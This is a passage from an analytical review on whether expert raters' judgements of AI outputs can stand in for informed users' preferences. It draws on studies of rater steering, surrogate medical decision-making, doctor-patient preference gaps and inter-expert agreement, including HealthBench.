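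A researcher could have shown either video truthfully, since a car that usually drives well may sometimes crash. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstrations represent how the system actually behaves. They recommend sampling demonstrations from the current system without filtering out failures. The same standard can be applied to an expert who informs lay raters about two replies. If she lists every error in one reply and leaves out the errors in the other, she is steering the raters even if everything she says is true.

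Accurate beliefs did not always lead to better training, either. Dandekar and colleagues found that the best results usually came from accurate beliefs. In simulations on a small grid, a system that made no random errors scored 7.92 when the simulated rater knew this, and 1.71 when the rater substantially overestimated its errors. But a system that made occasional errors scored 3.11 with a rater who thought it made none, and only 1.47 with a rater who knew the correct rate.

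Instructions can change people's choices without giving them new facts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared clips of the vehicle. They could judge a clip by the points the vehicle collects during the clip, or by how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A clip in which the vehicle picks up a few coins can win by the first rule and lose by the second if the vehicle in the other clip heads straight for the destination.

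All the participants knew the scoring system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to follow the first rule and ten to follow the second, and taught neither rule to another ten. Each trained group's choices fitted the rule it had learned much better than the control group's choices did. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, displaying each clip's score under one of the rules had a similar effect, although nobody told the participants to use it. In a third experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred moved choices slightly but significantly towards the first rule.

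The researchers wanted this effect, because an algorithm learns better when people follow the rule it assumes. They also stress that they were not trying to change what participants valued. The result is a reason to be cautious about the proxy claim. If a developer teaches lay raters a rubric that physicians wrote, and the lay raters then agree with physicians, the agreement alone cannot show whether they learned why accuracy matters or are just applying the rubric.

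*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a similar effect on ratings of chatbot replies. The researchers retrained language models to act less like an oracle when users asked subjective personal questions, then had people compare the original replies with the new ones. By default, people chose the new reply 46% of the time. A group asked to think about self-discovery chose it 53% of the time, which was only just significantly different from an even split. Nobody had learned anything new about the replies. The second group may have given the more considered answer, or the instruction may have told them which reply to prefer.

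Experimenters can limit steering by correcting only factual mistakes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes this limit for AI systems, and excludes moral disagreements from correction. The researchers had found earlier that correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed their educational preferences. They concede that what counts as a factual error can be uncertain. In the first section's terms, the experimenter should correct the user's perception of qualities but not change her weights.

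### What a full test would involve

A full test of the proxy claim would ask lay people to choose between two AI outputs, give them neutral facts about both, and ask them to choose again. It would compare their second choices with experts' choices on the same pairs. No published study appears to have done all of this, or to have shown lay raters an expert's critique of AI outputs before asking them to choose again.

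Existing experiments each cover part of the comparison between informed lay choices and expert choices. Decision-aid trials produce informed choices but do not match them with experts' choices. Liang and colleagues had the same people rate before and after learning the facts, but did not include experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos, saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and could then revise their ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. Planting errors would be just as useful in a study of lay raters.

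The choice of output pairs matters most in these experiments. Each output in a pair has to be better than the other in one respect. For example, one reply about a child's fever might be more accurate and the other easier to follow. The raters for that pair should be parents of young children.

A card with the facts should cover both replies and both qualities. It might show which reply has the right age limit, how often a delay at that age leads to serious harm, and how many parents finished reading each reply. Specialists who don't know which reply the expert raters preferred should write the card. The researchers could ask other people to guess from the card which reply its writers favour. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the card is not neutral.

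Lay raters would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

| Group | What raters see between their two choices | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about the replies | How often people change their minds anyway |
| Facts | The neutral card | The effect of information |
| Verdict | Which reply the experts preferred, without reasons | Deference to experts |
| Planted error | The card with one false statement | Whether people notice a mistake or accept whatever they read |

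The control group is essential because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. Without a control group, researchers would count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the card.

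Experts should also judge each pair twice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared how people annotated social influence before and after a period of annotation work. The experts named more of its possible consequences afterwards (an average of 2.28 before and 3.27 after), while the non-experts hardly changed (2.45 before and 2.51 after). If the work alone changes experts' judgements, it is unclear which of their ratings a lay person's informed choice should match.

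The planted errors would help researchers tell understanding from persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges and found that they accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, when a plausible explanation was included. On average, they became no better at telling the two apart. People may respond differently, but researchers who counted only how many lay raters moved towards the right reply could still mistake persuasion for understanding.

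In an invented example, 30 of 100 parents in the facts group first choose the experts' preferred reply. After reading the card, those 30 keep their choice and another 30 switch to it. In the control group, which gets no information, the number rises from 30 to 35, so the card accounts for about 25 of the 30 extra parents in the facts group.

The experts' choice now matches the informed choice of 60 parents, and the majority's first choice matches that of only 40, so a developer who trains one model for everybody would do better to follow the experts. But 70 parents made the same choice before and after being informed, 30 for the experts' reply and 40 for the other. A developer who could fit a chatbot to each parent's tastes would therefore do better to follow those tastes than the experts, even though most parents chose the experts' reply once informed.

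The researchers would have to settle on the facts on the card before seeing any results. Otherwise, a supporter of the proxy claim could say the card left something out whenever a parent disagreed with the experts, and a critic could say that any parent who came to agree was deferring to them. The verdict group helps with the second problem. If hearing the experts' verdict moved as many parents as reading the card did, the card's effect would be hard to tell apart from deference.

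Such a test would be expensive, but developers could run it on just a few hundred pairs in each field, such as medication, contracts or cover letters, to find out how far expert ratings can be trusted there. They would need to repeat it as models change, because an expert who can spot the errors of current models may not have time to find those of later ones.

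## Tests of whether professionals can predict what patients and clients want

Expert raters who judge on behalf of users usually have to predict what those users would choose if they were informed. Doctors and relatives make similar predictions when a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, as do lawyers when they guess whether a client would rather settle than go to trial. Medical researchers have measured the accuracy of such predictions by asking people who can still decide for themselves what they would want, then comparing their answers with other people's guesses.

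### Substituted judgment and best interests

People who decide for a patient can use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, or best interests, which means choosing what is good for the patient. Suppose an unconscious man needs dialysis and his doctors expect it to give him several good years, but he has often told his daughter that he would never accept it. Under substituted judgment she should refuse the treatment, while under best interests she has a good reason to accept it.

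Most American states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, and instruct the surrogate to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* But *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

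Raters can also follow either standard. They use substituted judgment when asked which reply a user would choose, and best interests when asked which reply would do the user the most good. The proxy claim is about substituted judgment for a user who knows the relevant facts.

### How often relatives and physicians guess correctly

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier review by the same three researchers, covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in situations such as a coma after a major stroke, and surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

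Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Later evidence on the effect of discussion is less clear. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reviews studies of surrogates' predictions, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, accuracy was 29% higher on average among surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient. In another, surrogates who listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not.

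Some errors come from surrogates' own attitudes. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own, and differences in how much risk people accept may explain some of their wrong guesses.

Physicians know more than relatives about the treatments but usually less about the patient. *Substituted judgment* asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation, both in their current health and with progressive dementia, and asked their close relatives and primary care providers to predict their answers. Shalowitz and colleagues report that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates. The match can be worse still in hospital records. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*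 cites a study in which treatment orders agreed with patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, although poor communication or record-keeping could explain some of the mismatch, along with wrong guesses.

All of these studies scored predictions against what patients said they wanted at the time. If a patient wanted resuscitation only because she overestimated how often it succeeds, a physician who correctly predicted her informed choice would be scored as wrong. So the physicians' low scores are good evidence that they misjudge patients' stated preferences, but weaker evidence that they misjudge informed ones.

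The percentage of correct predictions can also overstate a predictor's skill. A study of 200 pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatments for an acute stroke. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, hardly better than chance. Most patients made the same choices, so someone who always guessed the more common choice would have been right more often than the surrogates in the three decisions below.

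| Decision | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of Americans to derive a single rule, which predicts that a person will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In one of the surveys, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule uses no information about the individual, yet it predicted patients' choices correctly in 78.5% of cases, about as often as surrogates answering the same scenarios (78.4%).

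The surrogates were more accurate here than their usual 68%, probably because the researchers kept only scenarios that the surveys covered, and these tended to be easier. Many scenarios described recovery as "unlikely" without giving a number, so the researchers had to decide which descriptions counted as hopeful. The rule is also wrong about everyone who would want treatment even in a permanent coma.

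### What doctors believe patients care about

*Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health policy charity, uses "preference diagnosis" to mean a doctor's inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed. Expert raters have to make the same inference about lay users if their ratings are to stand in for users' informed preferences. Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors often misjudge what patients want without finding out, because a patient who regrets an operation may never tell them.

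Their most striking numbers come from a breast cancer survey that Lee and colleagues published in 2010:

| Priority | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the breast | 71% | 7% |
| Living as long as possible (patients considering chemotherapy) | 96% | 59% |
| Avoiding a prosthesis (patients considering reconstruction) | 0% | 35% |

Mulley and colleagues present the first two rows as doctors' estimates of how many patients hold each priority. But they explain the third by saying that no doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients, which is a count of doctors. If every row counts doctors, the second gap may not mean that doctors misjudged the typical patient, since 59% of patients did give priority to living longer. The first gap would still show a serious mistake, because 71% of doctors would have named a priority that only 7% of patients held.

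*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), the shorter version of the report in the BMJ, doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions. Mulley also received royalties from a distributor of decision aids. The figures are fair evidence that doctors can badly misjudge patients' priorities, but a poor measure of how often they do.

In a Canadian study of joint replacement, which Mulley and colleagues also describe, the experts' task was closer to a rater's. Expert physicians identified candidates for surgery from medical information alone. After a standard conversation about the options and their outcomes, only 8% to 15% of the patients wanted the operation. The physicians had been asked to judge whether surgery was medically suitable, not to predict what patients would want. But anyone who took their judgements as predictions of informed preferences would have been wrong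 about at least 85% of the patients.

### How physicians and patients weigh strokes against bleeding

Doctors and patients can also disagree when they have the same facts. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, lowers this risk but makes severe bleeding more likely. In Nova Scotia, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues interviewed 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it (*Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, 2001). Interviewers used flip charts to explain that, without treatment, 12 in 100 patients would have a stroke within two years and three would have a severe bleed.

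The interviewers assumed that warfarin prevented eight strokes per 100 patients and varied the number of extra bleeds, alternating between high and low numbers, until they found the most that each person would accept. Patients accepted 17.4 extra bleeds on average and physicians 10.3, or about 2.2 and 1.3 bleeds per stroke prevented. The patients' true average is probably higher, because the interviewers stopped at 22 extra bleeds and 57% of patients accepted that many.

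Some of this apparent difference in priorities may come from a difference in information. None of the patients had ever had a stroke or a severe bleed, and Tom Fahey notes in a commentary published with the study that patients who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. One interviewer saw all the physicians and another saw all the patients, which could also have contributed to the difference. Physicians who treated more people with the condition accepted more bleeds, which brought them closer to the patients' views. They may have learned what patients value, or seen enough bleeds to worry about them less.

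Physicians and patients who weigh strokes and bleeding differently can still make the same decision. The interviewers also fixed the extra bleeding at the rate found in trials, two per 100 patients, and asked how many strokes per 100 warfarin would have to prevent to be worth taking. Physicians needed 2.5 on average and patients 1.8, and no physician needed more than six. Since warfarin prevented about eight in people at this level of risk, all the physicians would have recommended it and most of the patients would have taken it. If it prevented only one, 74% of patients would still have taken it but only 38% of physicians would have recommended it. As with the accuracy weights in the second section, experts choose differently from lay users only when the actual trade-off is acceptable to one group and not the other.

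Researchers disagree about whether patients or doctors are more cautious. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that many elderly patients were far warier of blood thinners than doctors imagined, because they feared a bleed that would be hard to stop. In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between hypothetical treatments, and their choices showed that they weighted the outcomes differently. Fahey observes that such differences are hard to predict and vary in size and direction from one condition to another. A developer therefore cannot correct expert ratings with a standard adjustment, such as always giving readability a little more weight.

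### Choosing for oneself and advising someone else

Doctors may try to work out what a patient wants by asking themselves what they would do. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns against this because the patient may value the risks differently. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) randomly assigned American primary care physicians either to choose a treatment for themselves or to recommend one to a patient, and the two groups answered differently.

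The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* describes two treatment choices given to separate groups of physicians. One group considered two operations for colon cancer, both of which cured 80% of patients without complications. After the first operation, the remaining 20% died. After the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication, such as a colostomy or a wound infection. The other group considered a new bird flu that killed 10% of those infected. A treatment halved the death rate from the flu, but it also killed 1% of patients and permanently paralysed 4%.

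Doctors answered similar pairs of questions in two other studies. *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* compared surgeons' choices about whether to operate. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* included an intensive skin cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit.

| Doctors | Option | Chose it for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians, colon cancer | Operation with more deaths | 37.8% | 24.5% |
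| Primary care physicians, bird flu | No treatment, with more deaths | 62.9% | 48.5% |
| Surgeons | Surgery | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Physicians, melanoma | Intensive therapy | 7% | 3% |

In both of Ubel and colleagues' scenarios, the option with fewer deaths leaves four more people in 100 alive, but with a complication. The other option makes sense only for somebody who would rather die than have the complication. Some people may feel that way about paralysis, but few would about a wound infection. The researchers suggest that physicians were less prone to psychological distortions when recommending a treatment than when choosing for themselves. An expert's personal choice may therefore be a poor guide even to the expert's own considered preference. However, Ubel and colleagues call the best choice in each scenario debatable, and they surveyed only physicians, so the results don't show whether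 patients would have agreed with the physicians' own choices or with their recommendations.

The gap between what people choose for themselves and what they choose for others varies in direction. The surgeons were more willing to operate on a patient than to have surgery themselves, while the physicians in the melanoma study were less willing to recommend intensive therapy than to accept it. Healthy lay people in that study were more willing to recommend the therapy (21%) than to accept it (10%).

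Experts may not agree about what they would choose for themselves. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* asked university oncologists how they would proceed if they had cancer, and found no consensus for many forms of the disease. The oncologists probably had similar knowledge, so personal values may explain some of the disagreement.

"Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which reply would you give this user?" are different questions, and neither asks raters to predict what the user would prefer. A developer that wants predictions should ask for them in its instructions. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a review in which relatives guessed more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would.

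### What carries over to rating AI outputs

A relative acting as a patient's surrogate may have known the patient for 40 years, while a rater often sees only a prompt and can predict only what most people who write such prompts would want. The surrogate research suggests that this is less of a handicap than it seems, since a rule that ignored the individual predicted patients' wishes as accurately as their relatives did. But that rule was based on what members of the public said they wanted, not on experts' guesses. An expert without such data knows neither the individual user nor what most users want. A developer could provide the data by asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a reply they can follow, and showing raters the results.

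Researchers have since proposed algorithms called patient preference predictors to help make decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the algorithms might be biased against minority groups. A chatbot with similar software would have an advantage over a human rater because it can ask what the user needs before it answers.

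One bad rating does much less harm than an unwanted operation, and developers collect many ratings. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of correctly predicting which reply most informed users would choose. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of five will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 about 85%.

Pooling experts' judgments makes a mistake that most of them share more likely to prevail. If 71% of experts wrongly believe that users care most about one quality, as the breast cancer figures may imply about doctors, the majority of a panel of five will be right only 15% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 about 1% of the time. Physicians also partly share the views on bleeding that separate them from patients, so a larger panel of physicians would only have measured the physicians' view more precisely. Training a model on such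 a panel's ratings then passes the mistake on to every user, whereas a doctor who misjudges a patient affects one person.

The accuracy figures may not transfer well. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. People often have firm views about being kept alive in a coma, but few have them about how long a reply on tenancy law should be. *Prediction of life-story narrative* notes that surrogates guess better in more extreme scenarios, so 68% may be optimistic for everyday questions. Raters may have an easier task, though, because they compare replies they can read in full, while surrogates have to imagine an illness.

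Mulley and colleagues recommend that the British health service measure and publish how accurately doctors diagnose preferences. Developers could do the same in the full test from the previous section by asking the experts to predict which reply users would choose after learning the facts. The test should also compare the experts with a simple rule, such as picking the shorter reply unless it contains a serious error, because relatives who had known a patient for years predicted the patient's wishes no better than a rule derived from surveys.

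## How far expert raters agree with one another

Two expert raters who prefer different replies cannot both match the same user's informed preference. How often experts agree therefore limits how good a proxy the average expert can be. Suppose that two experts agree on a share a of comparisons. They may both be right about the user on those, but at most one of them can be right on the rest, so their average accuracy cannot exceed

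a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

In GDPval, two professionals who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, at most one could match an informed user's choice, so the average professional could match it at most 85.5% of the time, and only if both matched it whenever they agreed. High agreement would not guarantee that experts match informed users, since experts can make the same mistake about what users prefer.

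Raw agreement can overstate how consistent raters are, just as raw accuracy overstated the surrogates' skill in the stroke study, because two people who approve almost everything will usually agree. Researchers use three statistics that allow for this. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for scales and for any number of raters. The intraclass correlation (ICC), as usually reported, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. All three equal 1 when raters agree perfectly, and kappa and alpha can be negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict.

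### Physicians marking yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, includes tens of thousands of judgements by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that models generated most of the conversations and that the median conversation has 11 criteria.

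HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated and which apply to many conversations. Some concern emergency referrals. Physicians marked whether replies met these criteria, and OpenAI reported that the physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 of these judgements, which came from 186 physicians.

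The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. They were unanimous on the other 77.5%, which is above OpenAI's range, probably because OpenAI's measure gives both verdicts equal weight although "met" is far more common. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Treating every case as having two graders, as 94% did, kappa is only about 0.36, and when one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other agreed only about half the time.

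These physicians were applying criteria that colleagues had already approved. The figures don't measure whether two physicians would write similar rubrics for the same conversation, and nearly all of HealthBench's criteria come from rubrics written for a single conversation.

### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the met/not-met labels into three parts. Which physician gave the label accounts for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues. The typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts differed from the average by about 6.6 percentage points. Which criterion was being judged accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% is variation between individual cases that neither factor explains.

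The 81.8% includes real differences in quality between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model had no separate term for the case. The share due to disagreement can be roughly estimated. Two opposite labels on a case have a variance of 0.5 and two matching labels have none, so splits on 22.5% of cases produce a variance of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Around 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians disagreeing about the same reply, and very little of that comes from some physicians being stricter than others.

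Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 medical specialties and found no pair that differed reliably. Physicians grading within their own specialty agreed no more than others, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Missing information had the clearest effect on agreement. In a separate group decision, physicians had already sorted many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

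| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on whether physicians disagreed, and the margin of error rules out an increase in the odds of more than about 25%. This is surprising, but physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a reply makes clear the evidence is divided. Missing context can cause disagreement in a different way. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my tablets", a physician who imagines a blood thinner and one who imagines a hay fever pill will mark the same reassuring reply differently. Showing raters more about the user would probably reduce such disagreements, but the effect may be small,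 as these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether a dissenting grade was a firm view or one the physician would have changed a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, larger panels would help, since errors of this kind tend to cancel out.

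### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

A much smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), found disagreement that would not cancel out. It used 360 replies by four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and substance use. After 90 minutes of practice and discussion, three American-trained psychiatrists each rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a rubric that described each level.

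The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The ICC was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply communicates the chatbot's limits and when professional help is needed. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict.

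One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a high score required the reply to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The rubric probably widened the gap, because its description of a 4 includes both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where one is warranted, so a reply with only the referral meets half of the description.

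Jafari and colleagues traced the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. All three are recognisable positions within psychiatry, not misreadings of the rubric. The interviews are good evidence that these outlooks exist, but weaker evidence that they produced the scores, because people asked to explain hundreds of past ratings may describe their reasoning as more consistent than it was.

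Jafari and colleagues may have misread Rater C's harm scores. They say Rater C saw the most potential harm in the replies, citing averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, but the rubric in their appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used that scale, Rater C thought the replies almost harmless and still marked them down for boundaries and empathy, a less unified outlook than Jafari and colleagues describe.

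They also report that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm. Ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average was slightly higher still, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about 0.14 points. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed only slightly more where mistakes could be fatal than on other topics.

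### How both results can hold

The physicians' 2.4% and the psychiatrists' 0.087 are both intraclass correlations, but they measure different things. The 2.4% is the share of variation that depends on who is grading, so a low value is a good sign, while the 0.087 is the share that depends on the reply, so a low value is a bad sign. A panel could easily have low values for both if its members were equally strict on average but disagreed about individual replies.

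The tasks also differed, since HealthBench's physicians made yes-or-no decisions about narrow criteria while the psychiatrists rated replies on broad scales. Raters A and C would probably have agreed on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, but they disagreed about how much each of these matters. When a broad scale is split into narrow criteria, whoever assigns the points decides how much each criterion matters.

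HealthBench shows signs of the same kind of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas first attributed 15.8% of the variation to the criteria. When they allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, about half of that share, roughly 8% of the variation, shifted to this selective strictness. That is more than three times the 2.4% attributed to overall strictness. A physician who insisted on disclaimers, as Rater C did, but was lenient on everything else would add to the 8% but hardly at all to the 2.4%.

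The number of raters matters too. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists with different subspecialties, theoretical orientations and patients. One unusual rater on a panel of three affects two of its three pairs, but would have little influence among 186. The three psychiatrists may therefore disagree more than a typical pair would, and Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels. A low ICC can also mean that the replies were alike. If four recent models mostly write competent, cautious replies, a half-point difference between raters can be larger than the real differences between the replies.

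### Agreement on the verdict without agreement on the reasons

Experts sometimes agree almost perfectly on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience evaluated answers to 70 questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to a German university hospital's information centre. The centre's team had answered each question, as had ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023.

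| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the centre's answer | Found errors in the centre's answers | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 5 | 23 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 12 | 39 |

For preferences, alpha was 0.943. An evaluator favoured ChatGPT only three times, and each time the other two disagreed. That makes six disagreements among 210 pairs of verdicts, or 2.9%. Chance would produce 50%, and 1 − 2.9/50 is about 0.94. Alpha was only 0.486 for whether an answer contained factual errors, and −0.160 for the quality of the language.

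The near-perfect agreement on preferences is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases and may partly have been agreeing about who wrote the text. They were also among the study's authors, and the gap in quality was wide. Still, the result shows that a pairwise comparison can hide disagreement about facts. A reward model could learn a clear preference from these doctors, but correcting a lay reader's information gap requires knowing which statements were wrong, and the doctors often disagreed about that. The specialists writing the neutral card of facts in the test proposed earlier would face the same difficulty.

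Experts agree less on preferences when the outputs are closer in quality. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI paid five experts, four with doctorates, to rank AI-written reports on computer science questions. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55.0% of the time, if a tie from only one of them counts as disagreement. The researchers reported 82.9% with half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise 55% to 77.5% at most, so they must have applied a more generous rule. Agreement was clearly higher when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

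The five experts, all from the same field, also weighed the same qualities differently. One expert's overall rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with nearby expertise may suit developers better than deep experts for simulating general users. In their study, an AI judge's overall scores matched the experts' 66.7% of the time on questions near the experts' field and 58.7% of the time on questions the experts had written about their own research. Chance could easily produce that difference, since there were only 60 and 75 comparisons respectively. The suggestion is plausible, because a deep expert may care about details that nobody else would notice, but it is untested because no general users rated the reports.

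### Experts who change their minds or cannot state their criteria

The case for rubrics assumes that experts can write down what they value. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored patent-based business proposals. The experts described their backgrounds, then their scoring criteria, then their reasoning on some examples. Lin and colleagues edited parts of a language model to make it score proposals as each expert would.

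Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. One explanation is that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, so the criteria describe it badly. Another is that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring and were partly rationalising. A third is that the model, with only eight billion parameters, used the extra text poorly. The model matched an expert's exact score less than 40% of the time in every version, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But dietitians added criteria after seeing real answers, which is some independent evidence that a rubric can omit what its writer values.

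About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the sample size, but these percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so it may have been as small as eight scores. This is only weak evidence that experts' scores drift. If the drift is real, it explains part of the disagreement between experts, as unsteady preferences may explain part of the disagreement between general readers of prose.

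### What a panel's average stands for

Averaging ratings cancels random errors, but it works less well when raters hold different views. If Rater A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the reply. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging can create a set of values that no expert holds and nobody chose.

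However, the experts' average can still be the best available proxy even if no expert would defend that compromise, because it only has to match the informed user. In the first section's table, the user gave accuracy a weight of 0.6. Suppose one expert gives it 0.9 and prefers answer C, while another gives it 0.3 and prefers D. Their average scores are 6.0 for C and 7.4 for D, exactly the same as the informed user's, although neither expert gives accuracy the weight she does.

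The panel's result matched the user's informed choice only because of who was on the panel and how the developer combined their views. If a second expert with a weight of 0.9 joins, the averages become 6.5 for C and 7.3 for D, so D still wins. But if the three experts vote, C wins by two to one. Pairwise comparisons record only votes, so the third expert's strong objection to C counts no more than each of the other experts' slight preference for it. A developer training on these votes would move its model away from the user's informed choice, even though no expert made a mistake.

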